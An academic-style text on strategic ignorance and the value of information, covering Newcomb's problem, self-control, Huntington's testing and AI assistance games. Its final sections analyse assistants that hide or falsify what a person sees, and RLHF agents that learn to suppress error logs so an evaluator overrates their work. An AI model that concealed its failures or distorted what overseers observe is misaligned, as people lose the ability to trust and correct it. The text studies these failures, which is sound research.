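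Both changes are necessary. If an agent chose its rule after taking account of seeing a full box, the best rule would be to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues call the combination "updatelessness" and show that updateless versions of causal and evidential theory also earn the million. Functional decision theory adds a notion of logical causation, under which an agent's choice also fixes the output of every other copy of its decision procedure. Nobody can yet specify how an agent would learn these logical effects from observation, but this problem doesn't require them.

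The value-of-information test relies on the assumption that anything upstream of the decision has the same distribution under every policy, as in the single-agent models used so far. That assumption fails here because P depends on Π. If the large box has a fixed probability q of being full, as the test requires, taking both boxes earns 1,000,000q + 1,000 on average with or without the information link, so seeing the box has zero value. This is right for the causal agent, and MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work on incentives assumed causal agents. For the evidential agent, however, q falls from 1 to 0 when the box becomes visible.

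Part of the theorem that free information never hurts still holds. The policy of taking only the large box, whatever the agent sees, earns 1,000,000 in both versions, so the best policy is no worse when the box is visible. The evidential agent loses because it won't follow that policy. The firm with a window had the same problem, since it couldn't commit to producing 4. Schwarz identifies the condition that the evidential agent violates: each possible observation must be equally likely whether or not the agent looks, whichever act it would choose without looking.

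An ordinary diagram can show how the firm gains by boarding up its window, but not how the agent gains by covering its eyes. The firm acts before the rival chooses an output, so an ordinary arrow runs from the boards to the rival's decision. The predictor, however, has already filled or emptied the box when the agent covers its eyes. If we add a decision W about whether to look, its only path to the payoff runs through what the agent sees and which boxes it then takes. With the contents held fixed, the evidential agent loses 1,000 along this path by not looking, because it then leaves the small box. The gain of 1,000,000 comes entirely through Π.

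### Accuracy without dependence

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses structural equations to reach a similar graph, with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Sjölander compares theories by the average payoff if a policymaker could make everyone follow a given one. Causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if agents have correct models and their theory affects their payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the agent's theory also affects the payoff through the prediction.

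Let Δ be the amount by which switching everybody from evidential to causal theory would raise the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Causal theory does better if

$$\Delta < \frac{\text{small prize}}{\text{large prize}},$$

which is 0.001 with the usual sums. Sjölander compares the decision-theory variable to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, but objects that they don't formally separate what the agent believes from what is true.

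The equations also show that a predictor can be accurate without responding to the agent's theory. Suppose it bases its forecasts on education alone, and graduates nearly always leave the small box while other people nearly always take both. Its forecasts would be accurate, but teaching a graduate causal decision theory wouldn't make the predictor leave the other box empty.

Sjölander analyses only the closed box, but we can apply the same reasoning to an agent that can look inside. An evidential agent that covers its eyes gives up the small prize, so it gains only if this policy raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. If the predictor goes by education, covering its eyes costs the agent 1,000 whatever the box contains. The agent might still treat covering its eyes as evidence of a full box, if graduates tend to do it and the agent doesn't account for its own education. Its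 estimated utility would then rise while its real payoff fell. Not looking is strategic ignorance only if the prediction depends on the agent's policy.

It is unclear how often real predictions depend on the agent's policy in this way. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem can occur, but that taking both boxes is right in realistic versions. Everitt and colleagues think that similar problems are fairly common, and mention employers who judge whether staff are trustworthy and predictors that can read an AI system's source code. An evidential agent leaves the small box behind whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A predictor could easily be that accurate by using background traits, but one that runs the agent's code has to respond to its policy.

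### Is it rational not to look?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the evidential agent's willingness to buy a blindfold as a sign that its decision theory is wrong. They regard information as a tool that a rational agent can always ignore, and they find it "alarming" that an agent would expect to suffer from learning more. The agent that chooses its policy in advance earns the million without a blindfold.

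An agent that takes only the large box has to leave money it can see, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it should take both boxes. They reply that an agent inclined to take both almost always finds the large box empty. Given enough notice, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory would also commit in advance to leaving the small box. Defenders of causal decision theory, such as James Joyce, answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this because the predictor responds only to what an agent would do, not to how it reaches the decision.

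Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), who are themselves critics of evidential theory, give the best argument for paying not to look in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. In their version, the experimenters will reveal the contents of the large box unless the agent pays 1 dollar. The agent foresees that, once told, it would take both boxes. It would rather commit in advance to leaving the small one, but it can't, so its next best option is to pay the dollar and not be told.

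Ahmed and Salow defend a principle in *Don't Look Now* that supports this reading, although their examples are different. They argue that a rational agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without losing anything, and that looking first is good advice only when it creates this dependence. Suppose a machine could inspect the large box and follow instructions that the evidential agent gave it beforehand. The agent would be willing to tell the machine to leave the small box if the large one was full. It refuses to look for itself because, after looking, it would be free to choose differently.

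Causal agents may refuse free information too. Schwarz describes an agent that must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look through a window to see whether it is raining. A predictor has put 1 dollar in the black box if it expected the agent to look, and 2 dollars in the white box if it didn't. The agent thinks each equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which it expects to be worth 1 dollar on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this and takes the black box, which it valued at only 50 cents before looking. So it prefers not to look, even though the weather is unrelated to what the boxes contain.

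If the prediction depends on the agent's policy, and the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, not looking raises its payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore stronger against taking both boxes than against the blindfold.

Isaacs and Levinstein contrast this with a case where ignorance has no practical benefit. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90 per cent after tails and 10 per cent after heads. Whenever it is red, he may pay 1 dollar to make it red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he paid in an earlier round, so the chance of torture is between 50 and 90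 per cent. An evidential agent that cares much more about torture than about money therefore pays, though the coin has already landed and no later choice depends on the light. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that these probabilities rest on a disputed view of how to update when one doesn't know which round it is.

A mechanised graph has a path from John's decision rule to the light but none to the coin. Changing his rule can cost him a dollar but cannot save him from torture, whereas in Newcomb's problem changing the rule can fill the box. Rigging the light is belief corruption, even though John's goal is to avoid the torture itself and not to receive good news about it. In the gridworld, we could infer from an agent's fake diamonds that it was pursuing observed reward, but only by assuming that the agent was causal. An evidential agent may falsify its observations even when its utility node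 holds the real payoff.

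## People who keep information from themselves

The evidential agent covers its eyes because it foresees that it would take both boxes if it saw a full one. People can similarly distrust their own later choices, even without a predictor. A smoker who is trying to stop may prefer not to hear that cigarettes are slightly less harmful than they had feared. Other people avoid information because it would make them miserable.

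### A later self with other preferences

Suppose a person will be offered a treat tomorrow. It gives 4 units of pleasure at once and takes away either 6 or 12 units of health the day after, with equal probability. On any day, the person gives full weight to that day and half weight to every later day. Today they can find out which loss it will be without giving anything up, and they will remember it tomorrow. The table shows what the treat is worth to today's self and to tomorrow's.

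| Health cost | Value to tomorrow's self | Value to today's self |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| 12 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Unknown | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 |

If tomorrow's self doesn't know the cost, it abstains and both selves get 0. If it does know, it takes the treat whenever the cost is 6, which is half the time. The information is therefore worth 0.5 to tomorrow's self and −0.5 to today's, so today's self would rather not find out the cost.

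Impatience alone doesn't produce this result. If the person halved the weight again for each further day, a treat that reduced health by 6 would be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to today's self, and the information would be worth 0.25. In the original example, the two selves disagree because tomorrow's self gives pleasure twice as much weight as health, while today's self weighs them equally. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* credits Robert Strotz with showing that such a person's best plan today may no longer look best tomorrow, even if they learn nothing new. It credits David Laibson with the simple form of discounting used in the example.

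Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study an agent who consumes a good with an unknown effect on future welfare. The agent could learn the effect by free sampling but can't commit to what it will consume or learn later. They show that it may stop sampling before it knows the effect, and that this can be better for all its present and future selves than learning everything.

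In the example above, tomorrow's self loses from ignorance, but every self can gain from it if the treat keeps coming back. Suppose that after each offer there is a 75 per cent chance of another the next day, so that on average three more follow. A self that learns the cost expects to gain 0.5 from its own treat and lose 0.5 on each later one, a total of −1. If no self ever looks, each gets 0. In a second equilibrium, every self looks and gets −1. If a self expects its successors to look anyway, staying ignorant would only lose it the 0.5 from its own treat.

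Today's self doesn't always want complete ignorance. Suppose there is again a single offer, and the cost is 2, 6 or 12 with equal probability. A treat that costs only 2 is worth 1 to today's self.

| What tomorrow's self knows | When it takes the treat | Expected value to today's self |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always | −1.33 |
| The exact cost | if the cost is 2 or 6 | 0 |
| Only whether the cost is 2 | if the cost is 2 | 0.33 |

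The yes-or-no answer in the last row is a garbling of the exact cost, so a single agent with stable preferences could never do better with it than with the exact cost. But today's self does, because the answer allows the one treat that both selves want without distinguishing between the other two costs.

People may pass up free information because they procrastinate, not because they want to stay ignorant. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, consider a person who is unsure how much self-control they will have and can spend one period finding out. A person with consistent preferences always does so when it is beneficial, but a person with hyperbolic discounting, who weights the present too heavily in the way described above, may keep putting it off even when the information is free. An observer who sees only that someone hasn't looked can't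 tell whether the reason is procrastination or strategic ignorance.

### Value of information with several decisions

Learning the cost and taking the treat are two decisions, but the graphical test for value of information used so far covers only one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* extends the test to any number of decisions by an agent that maximises the sum of its utility nodes. An information link still has to be requisite, meaning it may tell the agent something new about utility downstream of the decision. We delete nonrequisite links one at a time and recheck the rest after each deletion, since removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. The original graph admits positive value of information for a chance node X at a decision D if and only if the link from X to D remains in the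 final graph.

As with a single decision, a link that fails the test never has value. The converse is harder to prove with several decisions because the agent can use a later decision to make up for information it lacked at an earlier one. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and the agent earns 1 if its second decision matches the result. If the agent sees the coin before its second decision, it gains nothing from also seeing it before the first.

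The proof therefore needs a payoff that the agent can't secure through its second decision alone. In a simplified version, a coin flip picks one of two envelopes, each containing a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The agent first chooses an envelope to open, then names an envelope and a colour. It earns 1 if the colour is right for the envelope it names, and another 1 if the coin picked that envelope. By the second decision, it has seen the coin and remembers which envelope it opened. If it also saw the coin before the first decision, it opens the picked envelope and earns 2. If it didn't, it opens the wrong envelope half the time and must then guess the colour, so its expected payoff in those cases is 1.5. Its overall average is then 1.75, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25.

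The theorem holds for graphs that are *soluble*, which means that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To check this, we give every decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for its rule, as in a mechanised graph. The graph is soluble if we can order the decisions so that, for each of them,

$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \mathbf{Fa}(D^i).$$

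Here $\Pi^{<i}$ stands for the rules of the earlier decisions, $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ for the utility nodes downstream of $D^i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$ for the decision together with what the agent observes when making it. The formula means that the earlier rules are d-separated from those utility nodes. The condition is also called "sufficient recall". An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always meets it, and so does an agent that forgets only what no longer matters.

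### Forgetting, and changing one's mind

Suppose a person leaves their keys on a hook or in a drawer at night, has forgotten where by the morning, and has time to look in only one place. Finding the keys on the hook is worth 2 because the hook is next to the door. Finding them in the drawer is worth 1, and not finding them is worth 0. The best place to look depends on the person's habit the night before, so the graph isn't soluble. If the evening self and the morning self both use the hook, the person gets 2. Both using the drawer is also stable, because neither self would gain by changing its habit alone, but then the person gets only 1.

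With a working memory, the morning self would look wherever the keys were, so the evening self would choose the hook. But by the standard definition, the memory has no value, because the best pair of habits earns 2 with or without it. The theorem leaves out remembered decisions because an agent that can settle an earlier decision in advance doesn't need to look it up later. For a person stuck with the drawer, the memory would be worth 1.

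Even for a person who forgets, therefore, free information cannot lower the best attainable expected utility. But such a person may choose sensibly at each moment and still not follow the policy that achieves it.

Changed preferences are a bigger problem, because there is no longer a single utility to maximise. The person offered the treat remembers everything, so solubility isn't the problem. If we use only the utility of today's self, the best policy is to abstain whatever the cost, so learning the cost is worth 0. If we use only the utility of tomorrow's self, learning the cost is worth 0.5. Today's self expects it to be worth −0.5. Neither calculation gives this value, because each assumes that the self whose utility we maximise also decides about the treat.

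We need to draw the selves as two decision-makers, each with its own decision and utility nodes. The 2022 paper leaves the extension of its criterion to several agents for future work, but the paths in this case are easy to follow. Let L be the decision to learn the cost, K what tomorrow's self knows, D the decision about the treat and $U_1$ the utility of today's self. The only directed path from L to $U_1$ is

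$$L \to K \to D \to U_1.$$

The decision D belongs to tomorrow's self, so this path passes through none of today's self's later decisions and gives an incentive for direct control. If D belonged to today's self, the path would give only an incentive for information, and by Blackwell's theorem today's self could never gain by making K less informative. The diagram can therefore show a gain from ignorance only if the modeller counts the person as two agents.

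Today's self has an advantage over the firm that boards up its window, because the firm has to convince a rival that it can't see. Tomorrow's self only has to go on thinking that the two costs are equally likely, and it doesn't have to know that anyone hid anything from it.

Not looking raises the real payoff from −0.5 to 0 as judged by today's self, which makes it strategic ignorance. It lowers the payoff by 0.5 as judged by tomorrow's self. If we weight all days equally, taking the treat at a cost of 6 loses 2, so the information has an expected value of −1 and ignorance is again better. Nobody ends up with an inflated estimate, whichever standard we choose, so this isn't belief corruption.

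### Guilt, dread and the test for Huntington's disease

Ignorance can also benefit a person now but harm them later. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and as a result those at risk ate significantly more. In the paper's model, people ignore the information because not knowing how fattening a meal is lets them enjoy it without guilt. Guilt depends on what the diner believes, so a diagram of this choice needs an arrow from belief to utility, unlike the diagram of the treat example.

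Strong evidence that people keep information from themselves comes from testing for Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder. Symptoms typically begin between the ages of 30 and 50, with death about 20 years later. The child of a parent with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and everybody who inherits the mutation eventually falls ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a genetic test to learn whether they have it. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, money and retirement. Even so, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms.

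The data came from PHAROS, a study that followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada between 1999 and 2010. None of the participants had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought they were to carry the mutation. An investigator also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result. Participants also filled in questionnaires about events in their lives.

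About 7 per cent took the test during the study, and about 5 per cent did so before showing any signs. The price doesn't seem to explain why so few took it. The laboratory fee was 200 to 300 dollars, and the consultations that most centres require perhaps doubled that. At the start, 20 per cent of participants said the financial cost was an important reason for not having taken the test, while 60 per cent said the same of preferring to live with uncertainty.

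The untested participants were also too optimistic. As their signs accumulated and their actual risk approached 100 per cent, the average risk they reported rose only from about 40 per cent to just over 50. Among participants whose signs made the investigators at least 99 per cent sure that they carried the mutation, the average reported risk was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance that they carried it.

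Untested people's behaviour matched their optimism. People who were certain they carried the mutation were more likely than those certain they didn't to retire, divorce, have a pregnancy (their own or a partner's), and make major changes to their finances or recreation. Untested people behaved like those who knew they didn't carry it, although acting on their actual risk should have put them somewhere in between. Even among untested people with a risk above 90 per cent, only the retirement rate showed any sign of a difference. The pregnancy result comes from a very small sample, and people who take the test may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the comparison is suggestive rather than exact.

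### A belief that one can choose

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a model of "optimal expectations", adapted from the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. A person first decides whether to take the test, and anyone who takes it has to believe the result. Those who decline may adopt any belief about their risk, but must then make the plans that would be best if the belief were true. While they wait, they enjoy the future they expect. Later they learn the truth and live with the consequences of their plans.

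Let p be the actual probability of carrying the mutation, π the probability the person believes, s their true state and a the plans that are best given π. Their total utility is

$$\delta\, \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid \pi] + \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid p].$$

The first term is comfort, weighted by δ, and the second is the expected outcome. Suppose a healthy person with the right plans gets 1, a sick person with the right plans gets 0, and the wrong plans subtract 0.9 in either case. The table is for a person with a 50 per cent risk who weights comfort and the outcome equally (δ = 1).

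| | Comfort | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No test, believes the risk is 50 per cent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| No test, believes there is no risk | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

A person who believes the risk is 50 per cent would gain 0.9 by taking the test, even though comfort counts towards their utility. Comfort here is expected utility, and an agent that updates by the rules of probability can't expect to raise it by staying ignorant, as we saw for an artificial agent rewarded according to its beliefs. The person does worse by taking the test, by 0.05, only if they would otherwise believe they are healthy. So in this model, the arrow from belief to welfare doesn't lead the person to avoid the test unless they are also free to hold a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

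For somebody who would otherwise believe there is no risk, the test is worth p(0.9 − δ) before any fee, where p is the risk and δ is the weight on comfort. If δ is 0.8, the test is worth 0.05 at a risk of 50 per cent and 0.09 at a risk of 90 per cent. These values are small, so in the model a small inconvenience can deter most people. They also rise with risk, which fits the finding that participants with more signs were more likely to take the test. If δ is 0.9 or more, the person never takes the test to learn their status.

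An ordinary model in which testing has a large hidden drawback doesn't explain why people's beliefs are too optimistic, because it leaves out the comfort those beliefs bring. And it could explain why people with a 90 per cent risk still plan as if they were healthy only if wrong plans harmed a healthy person at least nine times as much as a sick one. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather have children, or retire, too early or too late. Opinion was fairly evenly divided on both questions, which doesn't support such a large difference. Procrastination might explain why people delay the test, but in its simple form it doesn't explain their optimism.

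People who already know they are ill behave differently. In a second data set, 75 per cent of those who noticed symptoms before being tested later took the test to confirm that they were ill. They had no comforting belief to lose, and the result could serve as proof for a disability claim. This behaviour is hard to explain by a simple dislike of the test itself. But Oster and colleagues have to add a separate benefit from confirmation to their model to reproduce it.

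The evidence for overoptimism is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. Oster and colleagues say that their data barely distinguish this explanation from Guy Mayraz's model of wishful thinking. Jouini and Napp (2015), in *Subjective expectations and medical testing*, propose another version of optimal expectations for the same kind of data. In 2016, Oster and colleagues published a corrigendum to their paper that is relevant to anyone building on the details of the model.

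### Is comfort a payoff or an estimate?

Let T be the decision about the test, B the person's belief, A their plans and W their welfare. Two paths lead from the test to welfare:

$$T \to B \to A \to W \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \to B \to W.$$

The first path gives the person an incentive to get information, since a more accurate belief leads to better plans. The second gives them an incentive to control their own belief directly. Whether refusing the test is strategic ignorance or belief corruption depends on what the arrow from B to W represents.

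The comfort of not knowing may be a real payoff. Someone who spends fifteen years without dread has had fifteen better years, whatever the test would have shown. Welfare then includes comfort and rises from 1 to 1.05 without the test, so refusing it is strategic ignorance. Here the information affects the person's own mood, and they can't simply decide to stay cheerful after a bad result. Oster and colleagues take this view, writing that people who avoid the test "are not making a mistake" and warning that accidentally revealing someone's genetic status could leave that person worse off.

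On the other view, comfort is an estimate that the person mistakes for good news. The model computes comfort as the utility the person expects, but the person hopes to be healthy, not merely to expect to be. The real payoff is then the outcome alone. Without the test, the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1, which is belief corruption. This also does practical harm, because people act on the estimate and may put off retirement until they are too ill to enjoy it.

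Part of this disagreement goes away if we separate refusing the test from what the person believes afterwards. A person can decline the test and still estimate their risk at 50 per cent. If they find even odds easier to live with than the average of the two possible results, they gain comfort without exaggerating their chances, so even someone who doesn't count false comfort as a benefit may call their ignorance strategic. With the numbers in the table, living with even odds would have to be worth more than 0.95, nearly as much as being told they are healthy, to make up for the worse plans. If wrong plans subtracted 0.3 instead of 0.9, anything above 0.65 would be enough.

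The participants who said they preferred to live with uncertainty may have meant something like this. That is believable for those without signs of the disease, who on average put their risk at about 40 per cent when it was close to 50. It doesn't fit the people with unmistakable signs who put their risk at 52 per cent and planned as though it were zero. Their comfort may have been real, but they overestimated their health and relied on that estimate in their plans.

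Oster and colleagues suggest that a *less* accurate test might attract more people, because it would leave them some hope while still improving their plans a little. A person might then prefer the garbled result to the exact one, as today's self did with the cost of the treat.

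## An assistant that hides information from the person it helps

Today's self hid the cost of the treat because tomorrow's self had different preferences, but an AI assistant may hide information from a person even when both want the same outcome. Emmons and colleagues study this in assistance games, where a person and an assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it from the person's actions. In their version, each also sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees.

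An action is *observation-interfering* if the assistant has another action that would have the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. "More informative" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so the signal she gets is a garbling of the one she could have had. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as when an assistant is too busy fixing a fault to report it.

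An assistant that shares the person's reward often has a reason to report bad news. Suppose it is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, on a machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is working and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing and earn 0. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so she does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the average reward rises to 0.5, so an optimal assistant reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

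### A list with the wrong versions removed

This result changes when the assistant has private information. In another example, the person asks which of ten CUDA versions are available, and the assistant can remove any of them from the list before she sees it. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the machine's other software. She picks one to install, and the reward is 1 if it is both available and compatible. Suppose that eight versions are available and two of those are compatible. She picks a working version from the full list a quarter of the time, so the expected reward is 0.25. If the assistant removes the six available versions that are incompatible, the expected reward is 1.

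Each removal is an interfering action, because leaving the version on the list would tell the person more about what is available and change nothing else. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game includes such removals. The person doesn't have to know about them and can pick from the list as if nothing had been removed.

The assistant hides versions only because it has no other way to tell her which ones work. If it can send her messages large enough to include everything it has seen, some optimal pair of policies again involves no interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to persist in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

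### Single actions and whole policies

The filtered list seems to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts. The apparent contradiction comes from judging each removal by itself. Write C for which versions are compatible, A for the removals, O for the list the person sees, D for her choice and U for the reward. The assistant observes C, which gives the path

$$C \to A \to O \to D \to U.$$

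If we hold A fixed, the filtered list carries no information about C and is a garbling of the full list. If A follows the rule "remove whatever is incompatible", the filtered list shows exactly which available versions work. Neither list is then a garbling of the other, since the full list doesn't show compatibility and the filtered one leaves out the available versions that don't work.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference *at the policy level*. A policy interferes in this sense if the assistant could replace its rule for some step with another that has the same effects on the world and the reward, but makes the person's observation more informative when we consider the whole rule. The filter interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

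They prove that every assistance game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. At each step of the game, they consider the assistant's rules that belong to an optimal pair and select the one that leaves the person least uncertain about the state of the world, measured by entropy. Suppose another rule had the same effects but gave her more information. She could add the missing noise herself and act as before, so that rule would also belong to an optimal pair. But it would leave her less uncertain than the selected rule, which is impossible because they selected the rule that leaves her least uncertain.

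The argument we used for the faulty tracker display also applies to two agents that share one reward. A more informative policy can't lower the best expected reward they can reach together, as long as the person is free to change her own policy in response. The value of information is therefore again never negative.

The theorem still allows the assistant to overwrite individual observations. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace every reading with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement destroys a reading, but the person ends up knowing more. Harmless behaviour can also count as interference under the policy-level definition. An assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle counts as interfering, because trying it in front of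 the person would have shown her the door was locked.

The guarantee covers only the shared reward. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that can avoid being switched off by a person who knows less than it does. More communication never lowers their expected payoff in optimal play, but a limited channel can make the AI defer to the person less often. The guarantee also does not extend to games with an opponent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that an informed AI may leave a defender worse off even if it shares the defender's goal, because an attacker anticipates what it will reveal.

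### A question disguised as a choice

The assistant may also interfere to learn something. Suppose the person has to choose between two computers for a job, one with an ordinary AMD processor and the other with an ordinary Intel processor. She gets 1 if she chooses her preferred brand and 0 otherwise. Later, the assistant will choose between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics processors for another of her jobs. She gets 10 if it chooses the type she prefers and 0 otherwise. The assistant knows none of her preferences and considers each equally likely.

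If she sees the true specifications, she chooses by brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers. The assistant could instead make one of the two computers look like a graphics machine. Her choice then shows which type she prefers, which is the preference that matters, but she gets her favourite brand only half the time.

| What the person sees | How she chooses | First job | Later job | Total |
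|---|---|---|---|---|
| True specifications | by brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| A false choice of types | by apparent type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True specifications | by a code that signals her preferred type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True specifications and a question | by brand, and answers the question | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false display interferes at both levels, but the theorem still holds because the code in the third row does equally well. Under the code, she might pick the left-hand computer if she prefers graphics machines and the right-hand one if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible because she would have to ignore her preference between the two computers on offer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that could let a person and an assistant learn near-optimal policies through repeated interaction, so they might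 not need to agree on a code beforehand. Whether people would learn a code this way is an empirical question.

The assistant no longer needs the false display if she uses the code, or if the two can send each other messages. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that asking about each one would be a nuisance.

A person who believes the false display expects 1 from her first job but gets 0.5 on average. The assistant makes her less informed because it can then learn more from her choice, which it observes before making its own later decision. It gains nothing from her overestimate.

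### A summary instead of the manual

A person who makes mistakes may do better with less information even if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't and has nothing to learn from her. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of error, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to

$$\exp(\beta \times \text{expected utility}).$$

The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best option.

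Suppose she can run a command with either of two flags. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which flag is better. If β = 1 and she sees the manual, she picks the better flag 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. If she sees the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average, and she picks it 98 per cent of the time. Her choice therefore has an expected value of 3.928 with the summary and 3.862 with the manual.

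| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| No errors | 4 | 4 |

The manual is better than the summary for the most error-prone people, those with a β below about 0.77. Such a person makes many mistakes even when 4 is at stake, and the manual prevents most of the more harmful ones by showing her when 7 is at stake. Above that β the summary is better, but its advantage shrinks to zero as β grows, because a person who never errs earns 4 either way. Messages wouldn't remove the assistant's motive to hide information, because there is no private information to pass on.

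Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length does not affect the calculation. The person does worse with the manual because she is careless when she knows that little is at stake. The example therefore supports hiding complicated information less strongly than it first appears to, although a model that included the effort of reading might well give the same result.

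### Five products

A simulated game combines private information with human error. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person and the assistant share a reward equal to the sum of the chosen product's two qualities. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and may hide any number of products from her. She then chooses among the rest by the quality she can see, with Boltzmann errors. If the assistant must hide a fixed number of products, it does best to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality it can't see as 0.5.

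Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, in effect choosing for her. As her choices improved, the downside of hiding products grew. The assistant did best to hide more products when it could see more of their second qualities, and to hide nothing when it could see none of them.

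At the extremes, where the person chooses completely at random or never errs, we can work out the average reward exactly.

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant sees two | No errors, assistant sees none | No errors, assistant sees two | No errors, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
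| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For a person who never errs, the gain from hiding products is small, at most about 0.08. The gain also depends on the assistant having no other way to share what it knows. If the assistant saw all five second qualities and could report them, the person could pick the product with the highest sum.

### Feedback from someone who sees only the log

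So far, we have assumed that the assistant pursues the shared reward itself. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours what they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if these people see only part of what the model did. Their main example is again a CUDA installation, but this time the assistant learns to hide the errors.

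The assistant has installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, which works half the time. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes concealment, and the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the assistant had stopped. Suppose an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it conceals a failure. She then values the outcome at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

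| Policy | Real payoff | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's feedback favours the policy that hides errors, which raises her estimate of the payoff from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowers the real payoff from 3.5 to 3. This is belief corruption, but of the evaluator's belief rather than the agent's. Hiding errors gives the highest estimate as long as she thinks the chance of a concealed failure is below five sixths. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated evaluator, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

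For any policy, the average estimate equals the average real payoff plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher estimate and a higher overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower real payoff and a lower underestimation error. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best with the one that is best. They prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures, assuming that neither policy is both and that the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher estimate and a lower real payoff, and widening the gap this way requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

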